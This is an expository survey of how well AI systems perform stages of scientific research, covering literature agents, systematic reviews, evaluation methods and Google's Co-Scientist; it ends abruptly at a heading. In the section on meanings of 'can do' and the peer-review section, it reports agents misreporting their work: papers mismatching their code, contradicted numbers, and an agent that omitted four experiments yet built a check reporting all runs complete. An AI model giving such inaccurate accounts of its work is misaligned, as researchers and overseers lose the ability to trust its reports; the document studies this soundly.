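# Which Stages of Scientific Research AI Can and Cannot Do

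## The stages of research and how AI is tested on them

Scientific research produces new knowledge by asking a question, gathering evidence on it and submitting the answer to other people's criticism. Researchers have used AI for years, mostly in the form of specialised systems. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Language models are AI systems that can do a wider range of tasks. They learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or computer code in reply to instructions, so the same model can summarise papers, propose an explanation, write an analysis script and draft an article. How well it does these things varies a great deal from task to task, and judgements of its performance also depend on what counts as doing the work and who checks the result.

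### Seven stages

In a small study of whether compound X slows the growth of a certain yeast strain, a biologist does seven kinds of work.

| Stage | What it consists of | In the yeast study |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Finding and reading what others have established | Look for earlier tests of X, or of similar molecules, on yeast |
| Hypothesis | Proposing an answer that evidence could contradict | X blocks an enzyme the strain needs for its cell wall, so growth will slow |
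| Design | Deciding what evidence would settle the matter | Five doses, an untreated control, six cultures of each |
| Execution | Carrying out the plan | Mix the media, add the yeast, measure the cloudiness of each culture for a day |
| Analysis | Turning data into an estimate and an interpretation | Fit growth curves and judge whether the gap between doses exceeds the noise |
| Writing | Setting out the claim and its evidence | Draft the paper, with figures and references |
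| Checking | Finding out whether the result is right | Rerun the analysis, repeat the experiment, send the paper to reviewers |

Real studies seldom go through these stages in order. If the untreated cultures also grow slowly, the medium is probably at fault and the biologist goes back to execution. If a reviewer asks whether the solvent alone would have the same effect, the study returns to design. For this reason, *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the sequence "not strictly linear" and concludes that, when AI is used, an early mistake can grow in later stages unless someone checks for it between stages.

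Dividing research into seven stages is a convention. Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025) count six in *A Survey of AI Scientists*, while Kong and colleagues count eight because they treat figures, replies to reviewers, and posters and videos as separate stages. Separating design, execution and analysis is still useful, because a system can carry out a bad design flawlessly.

### Agents, scaffolds, pipelines and co-scientists

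On its own, a language model answers a request and stops. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps and uses tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment. To analyse the yeast data, an agent might open the file, write a script that fits the growth curves, run it, get an error message, fix the script and run it again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory, instructions and sometimes helper agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in much the same sense. Any test score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a poor scaffold can lower a strong model's score.

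A pipeline links several stages, using the output of one as the input to the next. For example, the script's growth rates go straight into a draft paper. A co-scientist is a system, often of several agents, that works under a scientist's direction. The biologist might ask it for ten explanations of why X slows growth, reject seven and ask it to refine the other three.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. This fits only some research agents. A biologist using the same model and scaffold may approve every step or read only the final report, so the degree of oversight needs a separate scale.

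### Autonomy levels

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, gives a five-level scale from purely human work to purely machine work.

- L0, human only. The biologist does and judges everything. A spreadsheet may help with the sums.
- L1, human-led and AI-assisted. The AI helps with bounded tasks and the person organises the inquiry. A chat model that explains a paper works at this level, and so does OpenScholar, a tool that answers questions from the scientific literature.
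- L2, AI-executed and human-verified. The AI does substantial work and a person decides whether to accept it. The survey splits this level in three: single-step execution, as in A-Lab, which makes new materials with robots; interactive work, as in Google's Co-Scientist, which develops hypotheses with a scientist; and whole pipelines, such as The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea to a drafted paper.
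- L3, AI-led and human-assisted. The AI would coordinate most of the study. In the yeast case it would choose the doses, notice a contaminated plate, abandon a failing hypothesis and call the biologist only for exceptions. The survey found no mature example.
- L4, AI-autonomous. The AI would find the question and carry it through to a validated result, with people auditing from outside. The survey treats this as an upper bound that no system had reached.

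The number of stages a system covers does not determine its level. The AI Scientist covers nearly every stage but is rated L2, because people still have to judge whether its papers are valid and new. Where there is doubt, the survey assigns the lowest level that fits what a system has demonstrated. A system's level therefore depends partly on its field. The survey finds higher autonomy more credible in computational and formal sciences, where checks are quick and cheap, than in fields that depend on physical experiments or delayed results.

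### Three meanings of "can do"

"AI can do the analysis" may mean that a system produces something that looks like an analysis, that it reliably produces a correct one, or that it does so without anyone checking. Much disagreement about AI in science comes from people using the same words to make these different claims.

The weakest claim a test can support is that an AI's output has the right form. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research directions. Almost all the directions came from scientists with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed them as follow-ups to their own papers. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of the conditions for a successful follow-up, with no time limit. The agents produced 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. On a separate list of integrity checks, 114 papers failed,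 most often because the paper did not match its own code (90 papers) or reported numbers that the recorded evidence contradicted (85). The marking was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item. Results also varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity list on 11 of its 15 papers, whereas six of the nine agents passed it on none, even when a paper had to pass only 90% of the items.

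An average score does not establish that an agent succeeds reliably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several kinds of reliability in 15 models. To measure consistency of outcome, they ran each task several times, took the share of successes p, computed (2p − 1)² and averaged over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. For example, two agents might each fit yeast growth curves correctly 80% of the time. Agent A succeeds every time on eight datasets out of ten and never on the other two, so its consistency is 1. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every dataset, so its consistency is 0.36. A biologist can learn which datasets not to give agent A, but agent B may fail on any dataset. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster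 than reliability across 24 months of model releases.

To work without human checking, a system must catch its own errors or at least flag doubtful cases. If an agent is right nine times in ten but doesn't indicate which answer is wrong, a person has to check all ten. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 of their runs. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that the work was complete, or had passed results that the evidence contradicted. In one run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its launch list and then built its completion check from that same list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though the four experiments were missing.

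### Tests scored by a verifier

A verifier is an automatic check that scores an output, such as a test suite for a program, a fixed metric, or a proof checker. Verifiers are objective, need few resources to run, and can be rerun by anyone, so most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) depend on them. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past data-science competitions and scores them with the competitions' own metrics.

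Scoring against a known answer limits what can be tested. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a fixed metric cannot capture how an agent chooses hypotheses, decides what evidence would settle a question, or recognizes that an approach has failed. A verifier can compare an agent's estimate of a yeast strain's growth rate with a known value, but it has no such value for whether a hypothesis was worth testing.

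Even on tasks that suit it, a verifier may accept work that a practitioner would reject. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a software project, to review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and got one attempt with no feedback, so METR draws a conclusion about how to interpret the scores, not about a fixed limit on the agents.

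### Blind peer review

Another approach is to send an AI-written paper to a conference or journal whose reviewers do not know who wrote it. This judges open-ended work by the ordinary standard of science, but reviewers apply that standard inconsistently. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has measured this inconsistency twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as the conference's chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the larger repeat in 2021.

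| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected splits if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The random figure comes from the acceptance rate p, which was 0.227 in 2021. Two committees that each accepted that share of papers by lottery would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after the first reviews, which count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

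In 2021, acceptance by one committee raised a paper's chance of acceptance by the other from 23% to about 49%, so acceptance does carry information. But a single acceptance is still weak evidence that a machine can do publishable research. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share. They found no correlation between score and later citations among accepted papers, though they did find one among rejected papers. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

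More recent results are similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public scores that two committees would have reached different decisions on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The estimate comes from a statistical model that somewhat overstated consistency when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

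Noise in peer review matters more when papers are cheap to produce. Kong and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $15 for a paper from The AI Scientist. If each paper had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one success, and Kirgis and colleagues note that nothing obliges the developer to mention the rejections. Sakana AI, which built The AI Scientist, did disclose its selection. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the team filtered the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and that one of the three papers it submitted to a workshop passed review.

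Reviewers also work mainly from the manuscript, so they can miss problems in the code and logs. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer-science papers and scored them with an automatic reviewer that read only the text. Papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 that this reviewer gave human submissions to ICLR 2025. When AI reviewers could also open the code and logs, Claude Code's average dropped by 0.85. Part of that drop may come from the change of reviewer, but Zhang and colleagues also inspected the files themselves and found numbers that did not match the experiments' output.

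### Grading by experts

The remaining option is to have people who know the problem well study the work at length. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider family of such tests, in which people assess performance on long, messy, real-world tasks by reading a few cases closely. Kirgis and colleagues call their version for research a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public and works on it without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The answer is not on the web or in the model's training data, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

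Testing in this depth is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues covered two machine-learning papers in five runs, two of them pilots, and gave each main run six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, but they knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own route to the answer. To check whether the scaffold caused the failures, the team repeated one experiment with a different model and scaffold and saw much the same failures. The scaffold is therefore less likely to be the cause, but two research questions are too few to represent science as a whole.

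Lee and colleagues tried to apply an expert standard without using experts' time to judge each paper. Their scientists set the conditions in advance, and an automatic judge applied them to all 135 papers in about 63 hours. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the highest-scoring agent in the test, so it may have been lenient towards its own work. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a paper could meet all of them and still be dull. Because the scientists supplied the research directions, the test does not measure how well AI chooses problems. All 15 directions can also be pursued in code alone, so the test excludes questions like the yeast one, which requires living cultures and a day's wait for each result.

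## Searching and summarising the literature

Searching and summarising the literature requires text rather than a laboratory, and anyone with access to a paper can check what an AI system has written about it. But a language model working from memory does this work badly. Asai, He and colleagues found in *OpenScholar* (2024) that GPT-4o, when asked for up-to-date citations in fields such as computer science and biomedicine, made them up in 78–90% of cases. Some invented references have since reached published papers. Literature agents avoid most of these errors through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from real papers and the model composes its answer from them. The citation then points to a paper that exists, but the agent may still have missed better papers or misread the one it cites.

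### Recall and precision

Suppose 100 papers are relevant to a question, and an agent returns 80 papers, 60 of them relevant. Its recall, the share of relevant papers it found, is 60/100, or 60%. Its precision, the share of returned papers that are relevant, is 60/80, or 75%. Many tests combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here.

Suppose an agent's literature search returns 20 irrelevant papers and misses 40 relevant ones. The reader can discard the irrelevant papers in an afternoon, but the missing ones are a worse problem because nothing in the agent's output shows that they exist. An agent can raise its recall, the share of relevant papers it finds, by returning more papers, and it would score 100% by returning the whole database. Neither recall nor precision, the share of returned papers that are relevant, therefore means much without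 the other.

Medical researchers usually report recall as "sensitivity", alongside specificity, the share of irrelevant papers that a system correctly rejects. When relevant papers are rare, a system can have high specificity but low precision. If 100 of 10,000 search results are relevant, a system with 97% recall and 98% specificity keeps 97 relevant papers and 198 irrelevant ones, so its precision is only 33%.

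Nobody knows every paper relevant to a real research question, so test designers often score search systems against the reference list of a published paper. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) shows that this standard is rough. A language model acting as a neutral judge rated only 51% of the human authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the papers chosen by the best automated rankers. Authors also cite founding papers and the software they used, and a search system's recall falls when it doesn't return these. The judge may assess relevance in the same way as the rankers, so the gap doesn't prove that the rankers chose better papers.

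### How a literature agent works

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) built the agent PaperQA2 at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, and describe it in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released OpenScholar two months later. If a biologist asks either system what is known about compound X and yeast growth, it works through roughly these steps.

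1. Turn the question into queries. OpenScholar's model writes keywords, because the academic search engine it uses copes badly with long questions. If older papers call X by another name and the keywords leave that name out, the agent may never see them.
2. Retrieve papers. OpenScholar stores 45 million open-access papers as 234 million passages of about 250 words, each with a string of numbers that represents its meaning. It takes the 100 passages closest to the question, then adds the ten most-cited papers for each keyword and ten results from a web search.
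3. Follow citations. PaperQA2 adds papers that cite, or appear in the references of, the relevant ones it already has. When Skarlinski and colleagues switched this tool off, the agent found the right paper significantly less often.
4. Rank the passages. A second model reads each passage together with the question and scores how well they match. PaperQA2 also has a language model summarise each passage with the question in view. This step raised accuracy with strong models and lowered it with weak ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.
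5. Write the answer. OpenScholar drafts a reply with citations, writes up to three comments on its own draft, fetches more passages if a comment points to a gap, and revises.
6. Check the claims. OpenScholar's model looks for statements that need a source and lack one, and inserts a citation from the retrieved passages. The same model wrote the statements, so a misreading at step 5 can survive the check.

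PaperQA2 can return to an earlier step when its results seem insufficient. It seldom did so, averaging 1.26 searches per question, but a version that ran the steps in a fixed order was significantly less accurate.

Errors at the last two steps are easier to measure than missed papers. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write 240 articles on human genes, then had experts grade statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. In the AI's articles, 13.5% of statements, or about one in seven, cited a source that did not support them, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia. Of the AI's 23 faulty statements, 12 contradicted or stretched the source, or had no support in it, and 10 cited the wrong source.

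A summary can also describe each source accurately and still misrepresent the field. A 2010 study linked the protein LEF1 in colorectal tumours to longer survival, and a 2011 study linked it to shorter survival. An agent that retrieves only one will present the question as settled. Skarlinski and colleagues built a variant of PaperQA2 to look for such conflicts. It took claims from 93 biology papers, searched for evidence against them and reported 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked. Other experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing the reasoning. They agreed with one another on 75.5% of claims but with the system on only 60%, so the 70% is probably partly due to how persuasive its explanations were.

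### Comparisons with experts

Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were working towards biology-related doctorates answered subsets of the same questions. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and were paid $3–12 per question as an incentive. PaperQA2 got 66.0% of all questions right and the people 67.7%, a difference well within the noise. The agent declined to answer about a fifth of the questions and got 85.2% of the rest right, against 73.8% for the people. Skarlinski and colleagues call this accuracy on answered questions "precision", which differs from the precision defined above, and the word "superhuman" in their title is partly based on it. Each question is about one obscure fact, so the test gives little evidence of whether an agent can cover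 a whole field.

OpenScholar was tested on the broader task of answering research questions. Doctoral students and postdocs wrote their own answers, taking about an hour over each, and 16 scientists compared 108 of these with the system's. They preferred OpenScholar 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it ran on a much smaller open model. GPT-4o without retrieval won only about a third of its comparisons. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* adds that OpenScholar's answers were much longer, averaging 1,447 and 706 words in the two versions against 424 for the experts. The scientists were therefore partly rewarding coverage, which a machine supplies easily, and an expert with a day to spend might have matched it. The work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Nature Asia (2026), its authors still held that such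 systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

### Deep-research agents

OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit sell agents that take the same method further. A deep-research agent breaks an open question into smaller ones, searches and reads, revises its plan based on what it finds, and repeats this until it has enough for a report. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, a pipeline of this kind raised recall about tenfold over a plain database search on 250 recent papers. However, the pipeline could read the full text of the paper whose references it had to find, whereas a scientist starting a project has only a question.

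Kong and colleagues conclude that AI systems are getting better at finding and summarising individual papers, but are still weak at citing faithfully, covering the literature completely and working out how several papers relate to one another. Completeness is hard to test because the agent decides when to stop, and a report with 150 references looks thorough even if it omits the most important study. *ScholarQuest* (2026) compares agents on equal terms by giving them a fixed collection of papers to search. It measures recall over the first 25 papers each agent returns, the first 100 and the full list. An agent's position can differ across these measures, and when 100 papers are relevant, no agent can score above 25% on the first 25, however good its full list.

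### Systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study that meets criteria set in advance, so that reviewers can combine the results. Doctors and governments rely on such reviews, particularly those from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes them on health questions. Reviewers first screen thousands of titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full and extract their data. Many reviews take more than a year. Because every stage leaves a record, researchers can compare AI with people in unusual detail.

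The strongest results for AI come from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint that compared a workflow named otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews and 4,495 data points from seven. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested a more cautious arrangement in six ongoing reviews. Claude extracted the data and a person checked it, while other reviewers did the same work without AI.

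| Task | Measure | With AI | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening (otto-SR) | Recall | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening (otto-SR) | Specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction (otto-SR) | Accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Extraction, AI checked by a person (Gartlehner and colleagues) | Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |

In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best human screener found only 77.5% of the relevant records in a sample of 800, while the best model found all of them. The comparison slightly favours the models because the team also used that sample to choose their prompts. Gartlehner and colleagues found a smaller gain in accuracy from using AI, but a median saving of 41 minutes per study. Major errors were about equally common with AI (2.5%) and without it (2.7%).

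The otto-SR team then used the workflow to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. They found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer, since the team was also updating the reviews. After two people had checked the output, the added evidence made the result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one.

Other tests are less encouraging. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, repeated the searches of 25 Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank the 144,120 abstracts by how likely they were to qualify. Of the papers reporting a study's main results, 79.4% ranked in the top 15%. But a reviewer working down the ranking would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find all of these papers, and 96% to find every eligible paper, including supplementary ones such as protocols and interim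 findings. ASReviewLab, a tool that learns from a reviewer's decisions, did not include 11% of the eligible papers in the first 500 it presented. Sung and colleagues conclude that people must still look at every abstract, though they say a better prompt might have helped GPT-5.

Studies disagree partly because their setups differ. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) collects results in which the choice of model alone decides whether screening is useful. On one review, GPT-3.5 kept 95.8% of the relevant papers but rejected only 11.6% of the irrelevant ones, so a person would still have to read nearly all the papers. GPT-4 kept 87.5% and rejected 85.5%. Another team tried 515 prompts on open models, and the best kept 72.2% of the relevant papers.

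How well AI screens papers also depends on the subject of the review. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared five models' decisions with those of epidemiologists who review research on dangerous pathogens such as Ebola and Lassa. A paper qualified only if it contained usable numbers, such as an incubation period, which is often unclear from the abstract. Two rounds of AI screening, on abstracts and then on full texts, reached a recall of 0.81. Recall rose to 0.92 when people screened the abstracts and the AI read only the full texts. Skipping the abstract round gave a recall of 0.89, but more than doubled the running time and let in more irrelevant papers. Later stages can't recover a study that an earlier one drops, so adding a stage can lower recall even when each stage looks accurate.

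Extracting data was harder still in that test. No model's average F1 score for filling in the data fields exceeded 0.67, because papers report the same quantity in different ways and split it by age, place or severity. Six epidemiologists inspected one model's output and found that it sometimes mistook a figure quoted from earlier work for a new finding, which can cause a single study to be counted twice. They rated the model 4.23 for disease parameters and 2.80 for transmission models on a scale from 1 (incompetent) to 7 (autonomous). The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.2, a generation behind the GPT-6 Astra that Lee and colleagues tested, so current models may do better. GPT-5.2 cost 96 times as much per run as an open model and scored about the same.

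The evidence favours using AI to speed up a review under supervision. In the epidemiology test, the open model took 20 hours to do work that would take people an estimated 385. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year research programme that found near-perfect extraction when experts supervised the AI, but it concludes that AI is "not yet" an independent agent. A Cochrane trial, described in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, should give a more direct answer by comparing AI tools with the ordinary human-only process inside real reviews. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

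### Which papers to trust, and whether an idea is new

Search systems have only crude ways to detect whether a relevant paper is wrong. OpenScholar gives some weight to citation counts when it ranks passages, and PaperQA2 passes the journal and the citation count to its model. Journals and citation counts reflect attention more than reliability, since a widely cited study can have a fatal flaw and a careful refutation published last month may not have been cited yet.

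Systematic reviewers assess studies with checklists that cover, for instance, whether a trial assigned its patients to treatments at random. Models complete these well. The otto-SR team measured their workflow's agreement with a reference standard at 0.98 and 0.95 on two checklists and 0.74 on a third, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the checklists rely on what a paper reports, so a model that fills one in correctly can still accept a paper with fabricated data, or one whose result other laboratories have failed to reproduce in unpublished work.

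Judging novelty requires an even more thorough search, because calling an idea new means claiming that no earlier paper contains it. If an agent's recall is 60% and one earlier paper has the idea, the agent has a 40% chance of missing it and wrongly calling the idea new, assuming that paper is as easy to find as the rest. It may well be harder to find, since it may use the vocabulary of another field. Skarlinski and colleagues gave their contradiction-finder 42 statements on which, to their knowledge, nobody had published anything, and it correctly reported a lack of evidence for 98% of them. This shows that the system seldom invents prior work, but the test didn't measure how often it overlooks prior work that exists, which is the error that matters for novelty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that only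 38% reported any method of checking novelty. Searching also can't settle how closely a hypothesis must resemble earlier work to count as old.

### What a person still has to do

The most ordinary obstacle is access to the full text of papers. In the epidemiology test, the software could download and match only 27% of the papers in the experts' collection, mainly because the rest were behind paywalls. The researchers fetched 1,004 closed papers by hand, and the models handled them about as well as the open ones. A university library subscription would therefore remove much of the problem, provided that the publisher's licence allows software to use the papers. When OpenScholar cannot open the full text, it works from the abstract alone, so it misses the details that most often limit a finding.

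Some evidence, such as unpublished negative results and trial data held by the companies that ran the trials, is not online in any form. Reviewers find it by writing to authors, searching trial registries and asking colleagues who else has tried the experiment. The tests above mostly leave this work out. Sung and colleagues, for example, did not search unpublished literature, and the epidemiology test covered only papers in English.

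People also have to decide what to make of studies that disagree. In the LEF1 case, a pathologist would want to know whether the two teams used the same antibody, defined a high level in the same way and followed similar patients for the same length of time. One study might be poor, both might be right about different patients, or it might be impossible to tell without a larger study. An agent can save a good deal of time by listing the differences between the two papers. But choosing among those explanations takes knowledge of how such measurements go wrong, and much of that knowledge never appears in the papers.

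## Proposing and ranking hypotheses

If a biologist asks a language model why compound X slows the growth of a yeast strain, the model can list fifty explanations in about a minute. X might block an enzyme that builds the cell wall, make the membrane leak, or bind the iron that the cells need. Most of the explanations will sound reasonable, and testing just one may take weeks. Ranking the hypotheses is therefore harder than proposing them, since the biologist must choose which few to test without any results to go on.

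Google's Co-Scientist both proposes and ranks hypotheses, and scientists have tested some of its proposals in the laboratory. The system is a team of agents that run on Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google first described it in 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), an announcement published the same day as the *Nature* paper, explains how the agents divide the work and introduces Hypothesis Generation, a tool that gives individual researchers access to the system.

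### From a goal to a proposal

The scientist writes a goal in ordinary language, with any relevant limits, such as the laboratory's available methods. A supervisor agent splits the goal into tasks and assigns them to six specialised agents, which can work at the same time.

| Agent | Receives | Returns | In the yeast study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | The goal, plus literature and data | First hypotheses | X blocks an enzyme that builds the cell wall |
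| Proximity | All the hypotheses so far | A map that groups similar ones | Three versions of the cell-wall idea go together |
| Reflection | A hypothesis | A review of its correctness, quality and novelty | An earlier paper found the walls intact |
| Ranking | Pairs of hypotheses | A winner for each pair and an updated ranking | The membrane idea beats the cell-wall idea |
| Evolution | The top-ranked hypotheses | Refined or combined versions | X makes the membrane leak, but only when iron is scarce |
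| Meta-review | The debates and tournament results | Feedback for the other agents and a final proposal | A research plan for the biologist to read |

The cycle then repeats, with the rewritten hypotheses competing against the old ones. Google DeepMind reports that the system uses most of its computing to check hypotheses against published work, through web search and databases such as ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and UniProt (proteins). The scientist can comment and redirect the search along the way.

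No step in this cycle involves an experiment. The system can detect when a hypothesis conflicts with a published result, but not when it is wrong for a reason that nobody has published.

### The tournament

The Ranking agent holds what Google DeepMind calls an "idea tournament". It takes two hypotheses at a time, runs a simulated scientific debate between them and picks a winner. To turn many such results into one ranking, it uses Elo ratings, a method that chess players know well. Every hypothesis has a rating. Before a match between A and B, the two ratings give an expected score for A:

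E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Here Ra and Rb are the ratings of A and B, and E is roughly A's chance of winning. Equal ratings give E = 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. After the match, A's rating changes:

new R = R + K(S − E)

S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose the membrane hypothesis, rated 1200, is compared with the cell-wall hypothesis, rated 1400, and K is 32. The gap divided by 400 is 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so E for the membrane hypothesis is 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 0.24. If the membrane hypothesis wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and moves to 1224, while the cell-wall hypothesis falls to 1376. If the cell-wall hypothesis had won, it would have gained only about 8 points, because it was already expected to win.

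Suppose the judge prefers A to B in 75% of their matches. By the same formula, A gains an average of K(0.75 − E) points per match, so its lead grows until E reaches 0.75, at about 191 points. Once ratings have settled, they reflect only how often the judge prefers one hypothesis to another.

A rating is also relative to the other entrants. If all fifty explanations for the yeast result are wrong, one still finishes first, and a rating of 1600 in one tournament can't be compared directly with 1600 in another. Small gaps mean little, because with K = 32 a single match between equally rated hypotheses moves each rating by 16 points. Running more matches reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge tends to favour more detailed hypotheses, extra matches will make that bias show more reliably in the ranking.

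Google DeepMind compares Co-Scientist's tournament method to AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, but Co-Scientist relies on a language model to pick the winner instead of the rules of a game. The tournament can therefore be no better than the model's ability to tell a good hypothesis from a bad one by reading it.

### How well models judge ideas

AI models are weak at judging whether a research idea is novel. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) collects 1,381 research ideas that human experts had already judged for novelty and asks several leading models to judge them too. The models' explanations closely resembled the experts', but their verdicts differed significantly. A scientist who reads only a model's reasoning could easily trust its ranking too much.

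Giving a model relevant papers to compare an idea with improves its novelty judgments less than one might expect. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI research, describes a method that finds related papers, compares the idea with the ten closest and scores its novelty. The survey reports a rank correlation of 0.384 between these scores and experts' ratings of 93 ideas, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model, reached 0.385.

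A novelty check can accept an idea that has already been published or reject one that is new, and *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) measures both errors. The test includes 380 proposals that are disguised copies of published work, along with genuine ideas that researchers went on to publish. Three of the checks come from earlier systems for generating or evaluating research, and the last is a strict setting of the new method, ClaimNov, that rejects a proposal if any of its central claims appears in earlier work.

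| Check | Disguised copies caught, of 380 | Genuine ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 98.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0.0% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 39.2% |
| ClaimNov, strict setting | 380 | 56.8% |

ResearchAgent's check rejects nearly everything and ScholarEval's rejects nothing, so neither gives useful information about an idea. In its normal setting, ClaimNov breaks a proposal into separate claims, looks for evidence on each, and weighs the proposal as a whole. It wrongly rejected 1.5% of the genuine ideas, compared with 11.8% when the same judge just read the most similar abstracts. Most good ideas contain some old parts, so a rule that penalizes any old part rejects many of them.

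None of these studies tested Co-Scientist's own judge, which may be better because it uses far more computation on each hypothesis than a single reading would take. Only laboratory experiments can show whether the hypotheses it ranks highest are true.

### Leukaemia

In its first laboratory tests, reported in 2025, Google looked for existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists chose a handful of the system's proposals to test, and several of the drugs inhibited tumour cells at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use in patients. Part of the credit for those successes belongs to the specialists, because they made the final selection.

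The *Nature* paper includes a case with less human help. The trade-press account *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents* (2026) reports that the system nominated the compound KIRA6 without additional human input. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, an enzyme in the cell's response to stress, and nobody had previously tested it against this type of leukaemia. It killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells.

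"Up to" refers to the best case, and the control cells show only that KIRA6 is selective, not whether Co-Scientist chooses compounds better than a person would. To find that out, the same laboratory would have to test compounds chosen by leukaemia specialists, or drawn at random from a drug library, and count the successes in each group. The *Nature* paper does report that the system compared favourably with human experts and other models, but on blinded ratings of novelty and potential impact. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, adds that the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail at those later steps.

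### Liver fibrosis

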